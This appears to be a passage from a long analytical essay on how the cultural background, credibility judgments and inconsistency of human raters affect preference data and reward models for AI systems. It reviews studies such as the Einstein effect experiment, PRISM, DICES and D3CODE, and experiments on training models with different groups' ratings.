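A rater who knows nothing about a claim may still have an opinion about the person making it. To separate the two, Hoogeveen, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *The Einstein effect provides global evidence for scientific source credibility effects*, showed 10,195 people in 24 countries two impressive-sounding but meaningless statements. They randomly paired one with a scientist in front of a chalkboard and the other with a spiritual guru in front of a starry sky. Since neither statement was true or false, the ratings measured only credibility.

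People in every country found the nonsense more credible when it came from the scientist than from the guru, by an average of 0.7 points on a seven-point scale. The researchers had expected no overall difference. About 76% of people rated the scientist's statement at or above the midpoint, compared with 55% for the guru's. The gap was smaller among religious people, who found the guru more credible than other people did but still rated the scientist higher.

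The gap ran in the same direction in every country but varied in size, and individuals differed much more than countries did. It was smallest in Japan, China and India, perhaps because the guru fitted local beliefs better there. Hoogeveen and colleagues are rightly reluctant to read much into this pattern, since the national samples differed widely in age and sex. Participants' average age ranged from 22 in Singapore to 58 in the Netherlands, and women made up 16% of the sample in Morocco and 85% in Romania.

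The researchers then looked at an existing survey of 117,191 people in 143 countries, which asked about trust in scientists and in traditional healers. On average, people trusted scientists more than healers in 140 of those countries. That makes it less likely that raters in one part of the world would accept the onion remedy on a healer's word while raters elsewhere would demand a clinical trial. Average trust could still differ a good deal between countries, and someone who trusts scientists more in general may still trust a grandmother's advice about colds.

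For *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023, with 12 questions about whether scientists are competent, honest, well-meaning and open to others' views. Average trust varied considerably between countries but was not low in any of them. Women, older people and more educated people trusted scientists more. The link between trust and political views differed between countries, so a company can't assume that a conservative rater in one country will trust the same sources as a conservative rater in another.

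Trust in scientists can vary even within Europe. *Outsciencing the scientists*, a study of seven European countries, found that the odds of trusting scientists were 1.41 times as high in Sweden as in France, but only 0.39 times as high in Ukraine as in France. If 70% of French people trusted scientists, a figure chosen only for illustration, about 77% of people in Sweden and 48% in Ukraine would.

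The 68-country survey may hide some of the disagreement that matters most for folk remedies. It defined science as understanding "from observation and testing", and Cologna and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out traditional and indigenous knowledge. A respondent who trusts both her doctor and her village healer had no way to show it. In Kenya, Nigeria, Ghana and India, the survey was in English, which probably overrepresented educated people. Its questions were also about scientists in general, but someone may trust physicists and not the researchers who test medicines.

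These studies give little support to a simple division between countries that trust science and countries that doubt it. They also suggest that a wider rater pool wouldn't stop raters from being swayed by mentions of research. If an answer says that "researchers have identified sulphur compounds in onions that fight infection", raters almost everywhere will probably find it more credible because it mentions researchers, whether or not the research exists.

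### Cues to lying

People also judge a statement by how the speaker puts it. Psychologists look for verbal cues to deceit, features of speech that are more common in lies than in true accounts, and some of these cues appear to depend on the speaker's background. *How researchers can make verbal lie detection more attractive for practitioners* (Vrij, Fisher and Leal, 2022) reviews research in which details about location were a sign of lying among North African and Pakistani speakers, but of truthfulness among Arab and White British speakers. Negations, such as denials, were a sign of lying among Arab and Pakistani speakers but were not a useful cue among White British and North African speakers.

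There are few such studies, and some are tiny. In a more substantial one, *Culture moderates changes in linguistic self-presentation and detail provision when deceiving others*, Taylor, Larner and colleagues (2017) asked 320 people to produce true and false statements about their experiences or opinions. When lying, White British and White European participants tended to use fewer words such as "I", as if to distance themselves from the lie, while Black African and South Asian participants tended to use more. Papantoniou, Papadakos and colleagues (2021) report in *Deception Detection in Text and Its Relation to the Cultural Dimension* that all the participants were recruited from community and religious centres in north-west England and wrote in English. The contrast therefore doesn't come simply from using different languages.

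If people learn what lying sounds like from those around them, they should be better at detecting lies told by members of their own culture. Papantoniou and colleagues list three experiments that compared lie detection within and across cultures. Participants were right only 54% to 59% of the time when judging members of their own culture, and 49% to 51% of the time, or about chance, when judging members of another. Two of the experiments used videos, so participants could also judge by faces and gestures.

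Some cues to truthfulness are similar across cultures. Truthful people give more detail and mention more complications, such as a friend who was waiting at the wrong entrance. In *Cross cultural verbal cues to deception*, truthful speakers gave an average of about 67 details of an event, and liars about 24. The difference held for British speakers and for South Asian speakers in both their first and second languages.

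Specific detail may work as a cue because people who were at an event have more to remember. A language model can add a street name or a date to a false answer as easily as to a true one. In the South African study, detail did little to help readers of AI-written news. South Africans ticked "specific details" for 19.4% of their correct judgments and 17.4% of their incorrect ones, and the other participants ticked it slightly more often when they were wrong.

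People almost everywhere can also be wrong about how liars behave. For *A World of Lies*, the Global Deception Research Team asked 2,320 people in 58 countries how they could tell when someone was lying. About 64% mentioned avoiding eye contact. A second survey brought the total to 75 countries, and the belief was found in all of them. Experiments have found that looking away has little to do with lying. Raters can't apply this belief to written answers, but it is an example of a mistake that recruiting raters from more countries wouldn't cancel out.

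Raters could also mistake unfamiliar phrasing for dishonesty. *Cultural differences in the efficacy of unexpected questions, sketching, and timeline methods* notes that observers tend to think even truthful non-native speakers are lying, possibly because of stereotypes about accents. If something similar happens in writing, a British rater might trust an accurate answer less because it follows the conventions of Nigerian English.

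A study from Japan bears more directly on misleading answers. In *The relationship between Japanese adults' age and self-reported verbal strategies when lying*, Tabata and Vrij (2023) asked 153 people how they make their lies convincing. Two of the reported strategies, making vague statements and adding irrelevant details, had not come up in earlier research in cultures where people usually speak more explicitly. The softened onion answer does both when it mentions sulphur compounds and families who swear by the remedy. Japanese raters might be quicker to see through it, but the study covered how people tell lies, not how they spot them.

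### Judging a claim without looking it up

Suppose a model tells a user that a pharmacy in Nairobi can sell her a certain painkiller without a prescription. The model names the right Kenyan regulator and correctly describes the rule for antibiotics, but it invents an exemption for the painkiller. Three raters each have two minutes to judge the answer, with no time to search.

The rater in Leeds recognises nothing in the answer, but she passes it because it reads well and mentions a regulator. That is a natural way to judge an unfamiliar claim. However, models can write fluently even when they are wrong, and experiments on training have found that raters fall for confident errors. Her trust in official bodies might be sensible, but it doesn't help her here because the regulator never said what the answer implies.

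A rater in Nairobi who buys the painkiller every month knows that the exemption is false. Her neighbour, who has never bought it, recognises the regulator and the antibiotics rule, and accepts the rest because those parts are right. He may be more confident than the rater in Leeds, and if he has to say on the form how he knows, he will truthfully tick "personal knowledge".

Local knowledge therefore helps a rater when it covers the claim itself, but can mislead her when it covers only related facts. The earlier jury example used a 90% accuracy rate for Nairobi raters judging claims about their own pharmacies. That figure is plausible for a rule they deal with every week, but probably too high for one they have only heard about. A company could reduce the problem by asking raters to mark each claim in an answer separately. The neighbour would then have to say whether he knew about the exemption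 or only about antibiotics.

A rating form could let raters say that they don't know. In the experiment with the scientist and the guru, the typical response was the midpoint of the scale, and Hoogeveen and colleagues think many people chose it to avoid passing judgment. If a form makes raters pick the better of two answers, those who are unsure still have to choose, and a slight preference for one answer's style or source may decide their choice.

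As in the jury example, adding raters helps only if enough of them know something about the disputed claim. Averaging worked well for headlines about COVID-19, which people had heard discussed for a year, but the average rating from all 56 South Africans still made the false articles slightly more credible than the true ones.

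## How raters of AI answers disagree: data labelled by country and background

Few datasets of human judgments about AI record who gave each judgment. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) searched 1,062 candidate papers for safety datasets that record both where raters come from and details such as age and gender, and found eight. Their raters judged safety, offence, hate speech or stereotypes. Two of the datasets, PRISM and DICES, include questions about truthfulness, but it is not the main subject of any of the eight.

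### Telling disagreement from noise

Suppose 100 raters in Leeds and 100 in Manila read the softened onion answer and say whether it would leave a typical reader believing that onions cure colds. In total, 110 of the 200 say yes. There are at least three ways to get that result:

- The places disagree. 80 people in Leeds say yes but only 30 in Manila do, and they would all give the same answer next week.
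- Individuals disagree. 55 people in each city say yes, and again they would all stick to their answers.
- Nobody has a view. Everyone guesses, with a 55% chance of saying yes each time.

The total is 55% in every case, but the cases differ in how often two judgments match.

| | Same rater, asked twice | Two raters in Leeds | Two raters in Manila | One rater from each city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
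| Places disagree | 100% | 68% | 58% | 38% |
| Individuals disagree | 100% | about 50% | about 50% | about 50% |
| Nobody has a view | about 50% | about 50% | about 50% | about 50% |

In the top row, two Leeds raters give the same answer 68% of the time, either both yes (0.8 × 0.8) or both no (0.2 × 0.2). A Leeds rater and a Manila rater give the same answer 38% of the time (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7).

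Researchers test whether location affects ratings by comparing agreement among raters from the same place with agreement between raters from different places. They can check whether a rater's answers are consistent only by asking the same person twice. Most datasets allow only the first test, and some allow neither.

### What the datasets ask about truth

PRISM is the most useful dataset for studying truthfulness. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, to talk to 21 language models. Participants chose their own topics and scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", without guidelines on what a good answer was. The sample still leans towards White, Western and educated people.

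Before the conversations, participants rated how important various qualities were to them in a model, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average scores for factuality ("factual and informative responses"), fluency and helpfulness were all between 86 and 89. The average was 54 for whether a model should reflect the participant's own values, and opinions on that varied widely.

The scores for factuality varied so little that large regions can't have differed much, though a small region could still be an exception. The standard deviation was about 15 points. If half the sample had valued factuality 10 points more on average than the other half, that gap alone would account for about a ninth of the variance.

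Almost everyone wanted factual answers, but they may still have disagreed about which answers were factual. PRISM asked participants how well their favourite model had done on the same qualities, and how much each quality had influenced their choice. But each person judged only their own conversations, so if someone in Kenya and someone in Britain gave different scores for factuality, they were scoring different answers, often on different topics. The scores were also only weakly related to what people had said beforehand was important.

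DICES avoids this problem because many people rated the same conversations. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) used conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. One part has 990 conversations and 173 raters in the US and India, with about 70 ratings per conversation. The other has 350 conversations, all rated by the same 123 Americans. The researchers later dropped 19 of them for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label.

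One question asked raters whether the conversation contained misinformation, meaning "theories that are demonstrably false or outdated". This covers only a narrow part of truthfulness. The softened onion answer would probably pass, since it contains no false theory. By comparison, eight questions covered harmful content. Experts who sorted the 350 conversations by topic put only about 7% under misinformation and another 7% under medicine.

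Raters also gave an overall verdict on safety, for which they were told to consider harmful content, bias and "any kind of misinformation (such as false claims, conspiracy theories)" together. *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well language models imitate people's answers, reproduces these instructions. An Indian rater who marked a reply as unsafe might therefore have thought it was false, rude or dangerous. Most comparisons between countries use this overall verdict.

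### How much region explains

*D3CODE* (2024), the largest of these datasets, measures only offence. Davani, Díaz and colleagues asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate how offensive they found 4,554 English-language social media comments. At least three people from each of eight world regions rated each comment. One comment called a man a child predator. Majorities in Latin America, Oceania, sub-Saharan Africa and the region around India found it offensive, while majorities in the other four regions, including North America, did not. The researchers did not ask whether the accusation was true.

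On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement corrected for chance ranged from 0.09 to 0.14 within regions and was about 0.10 between each region and the rest. Raters in sub-Saharan Africa agreed with each other about a third more than they agreed with outsiders, the largest difference of any region. The region around China showed no difference. These results look much more like the rows of the table where agreement is the same everywhere than the row where places disagree. Agreement was probably low partly because the researchers deliberately picked many comments that earlier raters had disagreed about.

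Low agreement also makes regional verdicts unreliable. If two people's ratings agree at 0.14, a standard formula for averaged ratings suggests that a dependable regional average needs about 25 people. Each region had roughly three or four raters per comment, so its majority verdict could easily change with different raters.

Regions also differed in how often people admitted that they didn't understand a comment. The rate was about 6% in North America, Oceania and Western Europe, but only 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and the region around China. Poor English can't explain the difference, since North Americans were among the most likely to say they didn't understand. People in some places might also tick an "I don't know" box on a truthfulness form more often than people elsewhere who know just as little.

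Saakyan and colleagues analysed all eight datasets the same way. They first placed each rater in a cultural zone on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which groups countries by their answers to the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. The zones don't always follow geography; a rater from Manila, for example, would fall in the Latin America zone. Where possible, the researchers chose the zone using the country where a rater was born or had lived longest. They trusted nationality less, partly because online workers with several nationalities may report the one that pays best.

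They then built a statistical model that predicted each rating from how harmful people generally found the item and how strict the rater generally was. They added age, gender and, where available, ethnicity to see how much of the difference in strictness these explained, and then added the cultural zone. The last column below gives the share of the differences in strictness that the zone explained beyond those characteristics. The other columns describe the raters who remained after exclusions.

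| Dataset | What people judged | Raters | Countries | Largest ethnic group | Extra share explained by zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Safety of chatbot answers | 1,303 | Born in 69 | White, 68% | 1.1% |
| DICES-990 | Safety of chatbot answers | 119 | Living in the US or India | Asian, 45% | 6.5% |
| D3CODE | Offensive comments | 4,309 | Living in 21 | Not recorded | 4.8% |
| CREHate | Toxic posts | 1,039 | Five nationalities | White, 65% | 1.1% |
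| NLPositionality | Hate speech | 505 | Lived longest in 16 | White, 62% | 2.1% (not significant) |
| Severity | How upsetting harmful topics are | 1,416 | Living in eight | Asian, 57% | 3.2% |
| DIVE | Harmful AI images | 636 | Born in 50, living in the UK or US | Asian, 40% | None |
| CulturalFrames | Stereotypes in AI images | 379 | Born in ten | Not recorded | 18.5% |

A rater pool can include many countries and still be narrow. NLPositionality's raters came from 16 countries, but 97% belonged to one cultural zone and about three quarters were in the youngest age group. DIVE's raters were born all over the world but lived in two countries. Their zone of birth predicted their ratings, but not after the researchers controlled for age, gender and ethnicity.

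The zone made a statistically significant difference in six of the eight datasets, and the average share it explained was 4.6%. That average depends heavily on CulturalFrames and falls to 2.7% without it. In CulturalFrames, raters from each culture judged their own set of images, so some of the difference could come from the images rather than the raters.

These are small shares of the variation in raters' strictness, which is itself fairly small. In CREHate, the variation between posts was about eight times the variation in raters' strictness, so ratings depended far more on the post's content than on the rater.

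### Small regional differences in a large pool

Other research also suggests that individuals differ more than groups do. Saakyan and colleagues cite several studies in which raters' past behaviour or moral values predicted their safety labels better than demographics did. A 2018 paper by Salminen and colleagues is titled *Online hate interpretation varies by country, but more by individual*.

In D3CODE, Davani and colleagues also sorted people into six groups by their answers to a questionnaire about moral values, such as loyalty and fairness. Members of one group agreed with each other more than people from any single region did. But members of another group agreed less with each other than with everyone else, so people with similar moral values don't always make similar judgments.

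A rater's country matters even when it explains only a small share of the variation between raters, because averaging many judgments reduces individual quirks but not shared tendencies. Suppose region explains 5% of the variation in strictness and individual differences explain the other 95%. If a company hires 40 raters from one region, about as many as worked on InstructGPT, averaging their judgments shrinks the individual part of the variance from 95 to 95/40, or about 2.4. The regional part stays at 5, about twice as large. With 1,000 raters from the same region, the individual part would nearly vanish and the regional part would still be 5.

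The country raters come from can therefore affect the reward model even when it poorly predicts how any one of them will rate an answer. These figures all come from ratings of harm and offence, so it is unknown whether ratings of truthfulness follow the same pattern.

### Items that only one group would flag

Regions can also differ in what they are strict about. One region might be strict about insults to religion and relaxed about sexual jokes, while another is the reverse. Both would have the same average strictness, so a rater's zone would seem to explain nothing about their ratings.

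Saakyan and colleagues therefore then analysed the items one by one. They sorted countries into four groups by whether their values were more traditional or secular, and whether people put more weight on security or self-expression. They called an item culturally sensitive if it was more likely than not that a majority in exactly one group would find it unsafe. One such item was an angry comment about the Roman Catholic Church. All five raters from one group thought it was offensive, and none of the eight from another did.

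In most of the datasets, about 10% of items were culturally sensitive. A company that left out the relevant group of raters would probably label those items as safe. When the researchers required 70% certainty instead of just over 50%, the share of culturally sensitive items fell to about 3%.

Chance probably accounts for some of the 10%, because small groups often split differently even when their cultures don't differ. If an item divided people evenly in every culture, and two groups had three raters each (the minimum the researchers accepted), their method would still call the item culturally sensitive about 22% of the time, by my calculation. That is close to a worst case, since most items don't divide people evenly.

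DICES gives a firmer result because it has far more raters per conversation. Of its 990 conversations, 107 were rated unsafe only by the group that includes India, and 23 only by the group that includes the US. An all-American pool would have rated those 107 safe. Some of these disagreements may be about what is true, since the overall verdict covered misinformation among other things, but it can't show how many.

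Saakyan and colleagues warn that if a company sides with whichever group of raters objects to an answer, its models could refuse too many requests. If the raters disagree about a fact, such as what a pharmacy in Nairobi can sell, the company can check it instead.

### Studies that found little difference

Two recent studies seem to show that raters' backgrounds hardly affect their judgments. For *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues collected more than 23,000 judgments from 550 people about what someone should do in a social dilemma. In one scenario, a manager who is as frightened of layoffs as the team asks whether to admit it, and 90% agreed that the manager should hide it. The researchers then compared how often different groups favoured actions that expressed a trait such as empathy.

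American, English and other raters made very similar choices. Each group chose the empathetic action 42% of the time, and the figures for assertiveness were 49%, 49% and 46%. The largest gap between age groups was also modest. People under 35 favoured empathy in 47% of their choices, compared with 41% to 42% for older people.

Only about 7% of the ratings came from people who were neither American nor English. Like the comparison of strictness, this comparison can also miss disagreements that cancel out in the average. If Americans wanted the frightened manager to be open and a grieving colleague to be reserved, while the English wanted the opposite, both groups would have chosen openness half the time. The ratings were also opinions about good advice, so even perfect agreement wouldn't show that people in the two countries find the same claims true.

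Candello, Azmat and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses*, recruited 57 people with various first languages, 34 in the Americas and 23 on other continents. Participants compared AI answers containing harmful or biased material with versions that another model had cleaned up. They preferred the cleaned-up answer 67% of the time, and neither location nor language had a statistically significant effect on this overall preference.

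A study this small can miss large effects. The odds of choosing the cleaned-up answer were roughly half as high for speakers of South Asian languages as for native English speakers, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. All the participants worked for the same multinational company, so they may have had more in common than other people from their countries would.

The overall result also hides a difference. On questions about fairness, both location and first language did matter. Non-native English speakers had 85% lower odds of choosing the cleaned-up version. (The paper calls this a lower probability, but 88% of all choices went to that version, so it must mean odds.)

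The judgment closest to accuracy was faithfulness, or whether the new version kept the meaning of the original. Participants split almost evenly on this, and no background factor had a significant effect. They could check faithfulness by comparing the two texts, without knowing anything about a particular country. The result fits the idea that background matters less when raters can see the evidence, but with only 57 participants it is weak evidence.

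In interviews with 17 of the participants, people said they found answers with typos or punctuation errors less credible and less competent, and several directly connected these errors with trust. Raters who judge this way may mark down a correct answer for a missing comma.

### Ratings that express no real preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many raters lack the opinions that all of this assumes they have. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions they have no view on, often to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

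The PRISM dataset of AI ratings includes 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges that the same person scored. In 136 of these pairs, or 20%, the two scores were at least 15 points apart on the 100-point scale. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions when a model replied to "Hello" with a friendly greeting and an offer of help.

The researchers also put the typical PRISM rater's own inconsistency rate at 56%, which is much higher. Both figures can be right only if the more consistent raters supplied most of the pairs.

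In 44 of the inconsistent cases, the prompt and the answer were the same both times. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the rater had no real preference in 25 of these and had made one up on the spot in 14. They attributed four to errors such as careless reading, and one to a genuine opinion that hadn't settled. This sorting relies on their own reading of each case. Some scores may instead have changed because PRISM's participants rated up to four answers side by side. The same greeting may have looked dull next to one set of answers and excellent next to another.

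In a second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing. For prompts with equivalent meanings, about one in six pairs of ratings differed by more than 30 points.

Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. The scale may cause part of that difference, since a rater who scores almost everything above 95 has little room to be inconsistent.

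Demographics, politics and personality explained almost none of the inconsistency. A company therefore can't avoid it by hiring in different countries, and an inconsistent pool isn't necessarily culturally narrow. Asking raters a few questions twice would be a better check. It would also protect a careful rater who is the only one from her country, because her answers will be consistent even if she disagrees with everyone else.

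Factual answers may be especially prone to empty ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues include routine factual answers and greetings among the content that gives people little reason to prefer one response over another. If a rater in Leeds has to choose between two closing times for a pharmacy in Nairobi and doesn't look them up, her recorded preference is a guess.

Repeating a question won't reveal that raters understand it differently, because each rater can still answer consistently. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean comforting. Ghafouri and colleagues list honesty among the words that raters can interpret differently. If people in different countries disagree about whether an innocent mistake is dishonest, as the small studies of lying suggest, their ratings would look the same as the row of the table where places disagree. A company would have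 to ask raters what they meant to detect this difference in meaning.

### Answers that are too alike

Raters can also seem to agree because the answers they are choosing between are so similar. Taubenfeld and colleagues compared advice from ten models from different families. Even on dilemmas that divide people evenly, the models' agreement averaged at least 83%. If a company uses models like these to generate several answers, raters may never see the one they would have preferred.

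This problem was one of the reasons for creating Community Alignment, a dataset of people's preferences between AI answers. The project behind it surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared their preferences with the answers of 21 models. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), the paper that introduced the dataset, argues that the usual ways of collecting preferences cannot teach a model certain preferences. It recommends that developers be able to represent people's preferences, but not that models follow all of them.

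Community Alignment records which answers people prefer, not which they think are true, but the same difficulty applies to truthfulness. Suppose every candidate answer to the onion question is a version of the softened one. Raters in Leeds who wanted to read that the remedy doesn't work can only rank one softened answer above another. Their rankings may look much like those from Manila, and the company could wrongly conclude that people in the two cities want the same thing.

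## What happens when the raters or the truth labels are changed: training experiments

Disagreement between raters matters to users only if it changes how the trained model behaves. Researchers can test this directly by training copies of the same model on ratings from different groups of people and comparing the copies' behavior. This is expensive, because they have to pay for the ratings, record who gave them and train a new model for every group. The fullest attempt varied the raters but didn't measure truthfulness. Another experiment trained models on truth labels without varying who supplied them.

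### The same models, trained on different groups

For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person read five AI answers to prompts about gender and rated every answer for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings. Participants did not rate truthfulness. The survey defined helpfulness as clarity, completeness and relevance, so a false answer with those qualities could have received the top helpfulness rating.

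Groups rated the same answers differently. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating, and Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness. (The paper says that men rated answers "18% less toxic", but the figure comes from an odds ratio.)

In the extended version of the paper (2025), living in Germany rather than the US had no statistically significant effect on any of the five ratings. Germans had 14% lower odds of finding an answer more helpful, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time. With more than 500 people in each country, a big difference would probably have shown up. But both countries are rich and Western, and the Germans were reading machine translations, so this is weak evidence of how people in Manila or Nairobi would rate the answers.

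The researchers then trained seven open models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). For each of three comparisons, they trained one copy of each model on each group's ratings, using the same number of ratings from both groups. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, the AI judge, scored the copies' answers. The last column of the table shows the seven models' average result on a separate test of general knowledge.

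| Copies compared | What the AI judge scored | Difference in the judge's score | Difference in general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's ratings minus men's | Toxicity, from 0 to 1 | −0.035 | +0.8 points |
| Liberals' ratings minus conservatives' | Emotional awareness, 0 or 1 | +0.049 | −0.1 points |
| White people's ratings minus Black people's | Emotional awareness, 0 or 1 | +0.046 | −0.2 points |

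The differences in the judge's scores are statistically significant and range from 3.4 to 5.0 percentage points, according to the paper's introduction, where the rounding is slightly different. The choice of raters therefore changed the models, but only in the quality the raters had judged. Copies trained on women's toxicity ratings were as emotionally aware as copies trained on men's.

Ali and colleagues trained separate copies of the model only for groups whose ratings had differed. American and German ratings hadn't differed much, so the team left that comparison out. That was a sensible use of their budget, but it means even this experiment didn't test what happens to a model when its raters come from another country.

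Black and conservative participants gave higher marks for emotional awareness, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower on it. Perhaps generous raters distinguish less between good and bad answers, so a model learns less from their ratings. Or GPT-4o-mini, the judge, may apply a standard of emotional awareness closer to that of White liberals, in which case the models were less aware only by that standard. The researchers compared the judge's scores with those of two human experts on 50 answers and found 85% agreement, but this doesn't rule out the second explanation if the experts share the same standard.

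An experiment on honesty would have the same problem. If people in Leeds and Manila disagree about whether the softened onion answer is misleading, using an AI judge to compare models trained on each city's ratings would measure how closely each model agrees with the judge, not how honest it is.

The general-knowledge test came closest to measuring accuracy in this experiment. It used 1,000 questions from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam in subjects such as history and science. The gaps between copies of a model trained on different groups' ratings had no consistent direction. In the largest model, the copy trained on liberals' ratings scored 2.8 points higher than the one trained on conservatives' ratings, but in a 7-billion-parameter model it scored 2.7 points lower. Two of the seven models scored about 25% before any of this training, which is what guessing would achieve. Ali and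 colleagues stress that the test wasn't meant to evaluate their training, and there is no obvious reason why training on ratings of rudeness and empathy would change what a model knows about history. Still, the results are mildly reassuring, because they suggest that a company that collects only judgments of tone from a narrow pool will probably not make its model less knowledgeable.

### Keeping disagreement in the data

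On average, about three people rated the toxicity of each answer, and they disagreed on roughly 85% of the answers. Ali and colleagues tried five ways of handling these disagreements and measured how much each reduced the models' toxicity.

| What the models trained on | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | 0.242 |
| The average rating for each answer | 0.229 |
| The most common rating for each answer | 0.158 |
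| One rater's rating, chosen at random | 0.146 |
| Only answers that all raters agreed on | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating worked about 53% better than majority voting. The researchers conclude that disagreement among raters carries information that majority voting discards, much as Aroyo and Welty had argued a decade earlier.

Their own figures suggest a narrower explanation. Averaging also reduces each answer's ratings to a single label, and it did nearly as well as keeping every rating. Suppose three people rate an answer 1, 1 and 5 for toxicity. The majority label is 1, but the average is 2.3, which rounds to 2. The averaged label loses the disagreement but still reflects the strong objection, and that may be what helped. The poor result for unanimous answers can be explained by the small amount of data left, only about 15%.

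This matters for truthfulness because objecting to a factual claim is different from finding an answer offensive. If one of three raters finds an answer insulting, it has insulted someone, and a more cautious model is the natural response. If one of three raters thinks that a Nairobi pharmacy needs a prescription for a certain painkiller, she may be the only one who knows the rule or the only one who has it wrong. Giving her objection some weight improves the label if she is right and makes it worse if she is wrong.

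The technical choices also mattered more than the choice of group. Switching from majority voting to individual ratings changed toxicity by 0.084, more than twice the gap between women's and men's ratings. When the researchers trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together, using the same people's ratings, one algorithm reduced toxicity by 0.159 and another by 0.020. Technical choices may not outweigh the choice of group if the groups differ more than these did.

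### Training on facts alone

In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on facts rather than opinions, a possible remedy if raters' opinions are a source of bias. They found that the resulting models favoured left-leaning political statements.

The researchers used four sets of true and false statements. One came from TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions, one from claims based on Wikipedia, and one from school-style science questions. The fourth contained 4,000 very simple facts and falsehoods that GPT-4 and Google's Gemini wrote. On each set, the researchers trained three sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, to score true statements above false ones. They ran each of the 12 combinations five times.

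The 12 reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements written by GPT-3.5. In one pair, the left-leaning statement is that investing in clean energy will create jobs, and the right-leaning one is that subsidies for clean energy distort the market. Eleven of the 12 models gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average, and the larger models usually leaned further left. Three existing reward models trained on ordinary human preferences also leaned left.

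Eleven out of 12 is weaker evidence here than 11 heads in 12 independent coin tosses would be. All 12 reward models came from the same family and scored the same statements, so any quirk of Pythia or of GPT-3.5's writing would have affected every result. The statements are also mostly opinions about what governments should do. A model that has learned only to tell facts from falsehoods still gives these opinions scores, but a higher score for one side need not mean that the model classifies that side as more truthful.

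Fulay and colleagues tested two explanations for the models' left lean. The more obvious one was that the supposedly neutral training data contained political content. They searched for it with keywords, checked the matches by hand, and used GPT-3.5 to look through a sample. About 2% of the TruthfulQA data was political, as was less than 1% of the other data, including 35 science questions about climate change. They removed all of this content before training, but the models still leaned left.

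The researchers also tested whether style could explain the political lean. If false statements in the data contained more words like "not", and right-leaning statements did too, a reward model could learn to score both lower. So they trained a very simple model that uses only sequences of up to three words. If this kind of style were responsible, the simple model should have leaned the same way as the large ones. It did for the facts written by GPT-4 and Gemini, but not for the other three sets. Subtler features of style, such as sounding like an encyclopaedia, could still have played a part, because a model limited to three-word sequences wouldn't detect them.

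Another possible explanation is that left-leaning positions are closer to the facts, at least on some topics. Climate change would be the clearest case, and the three ordinary reward models did lean strongly left on it. But the models trained on facts didn't lean especially far left there. Their published regression coefficients add up to an advantage for left-leaning statements of 0.07 on climate, compared with 0.23 on labour unions and 0.12 on LGBTQ+ rights, where much of the argument is about values. On the death penalty, right-leaning statements had an advantage of 0.15. This is not the pattern one would expect if the models had learned the facts about climate and were applying them.

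*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues more broadly that the goals companies train models to meet already overlap with left-leaning principles. This might explain the left-leaning bias of the ordinary reward models, whose raters had rewarded harmless answers. It fits the models trained on facts less well, because they were trained to favor accuracy about science and Wikipedia entries rather than consideration for others.

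Fulay and colleagues did not settle the cause. Their results show that removing raters' opinions from the data doesn't guarantee a politically neutral reward model, but they don't show that truth itself leans left. The researchers also acknowledge that their "left" and "right" are American categories, and nobody knows how the same models would score statements from an election in Kenya.

### What the reward model already favoured

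The most likely remaining cause is the text a reward model was trained on before it was trained to score answers. Developers build reward models from existing language models, which have already been trained on a great deal of human writing.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) showed that a reward model's values can depend on the pretrained model it starts from. The researchers had reward models score every word in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They compared two reward models by the same developer, trained on the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma scored variations of "love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama scored variations of "freedom" highest.

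The researchers then trained their own pairs of reward models, changing only the starting model. The gap between the Gemma and Llama reward models narrowed at first, as both learned from the same human choices, but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. Removing most of the difference took roughly 100,000 preferences or more, and reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after that many. A pair that another team trained on more than 630,000 preferences, using a method that preserves more of the original model, also kept a clear gap.

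Christian and colleagues measured words connected with achievement and with relationships, not political statements, and they trained on preferences instead of facts. Their experiment therefore doesn't replicate Fulay and colleagues', but it does make an inherited lean plausible. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (2026) studies the related question of how the later stages of training change whom AI fact-checkers believe. It treats its results on political parties as secondary because other factors could explain them.

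Values inherited from pretraining also make rater pools harder to study. Christian and colleagues' results mean that the reward model starts with such values, just as the chat model does. If a company hires raters in Nairobi and its model still sounds American, the raters may have had too little influence to overcome the text both models were pretrained on.

### Audits of reward models

Some researchers instead take finished reward models, whose raters are mostly unknown, and ask whose opinions the scores resemble.

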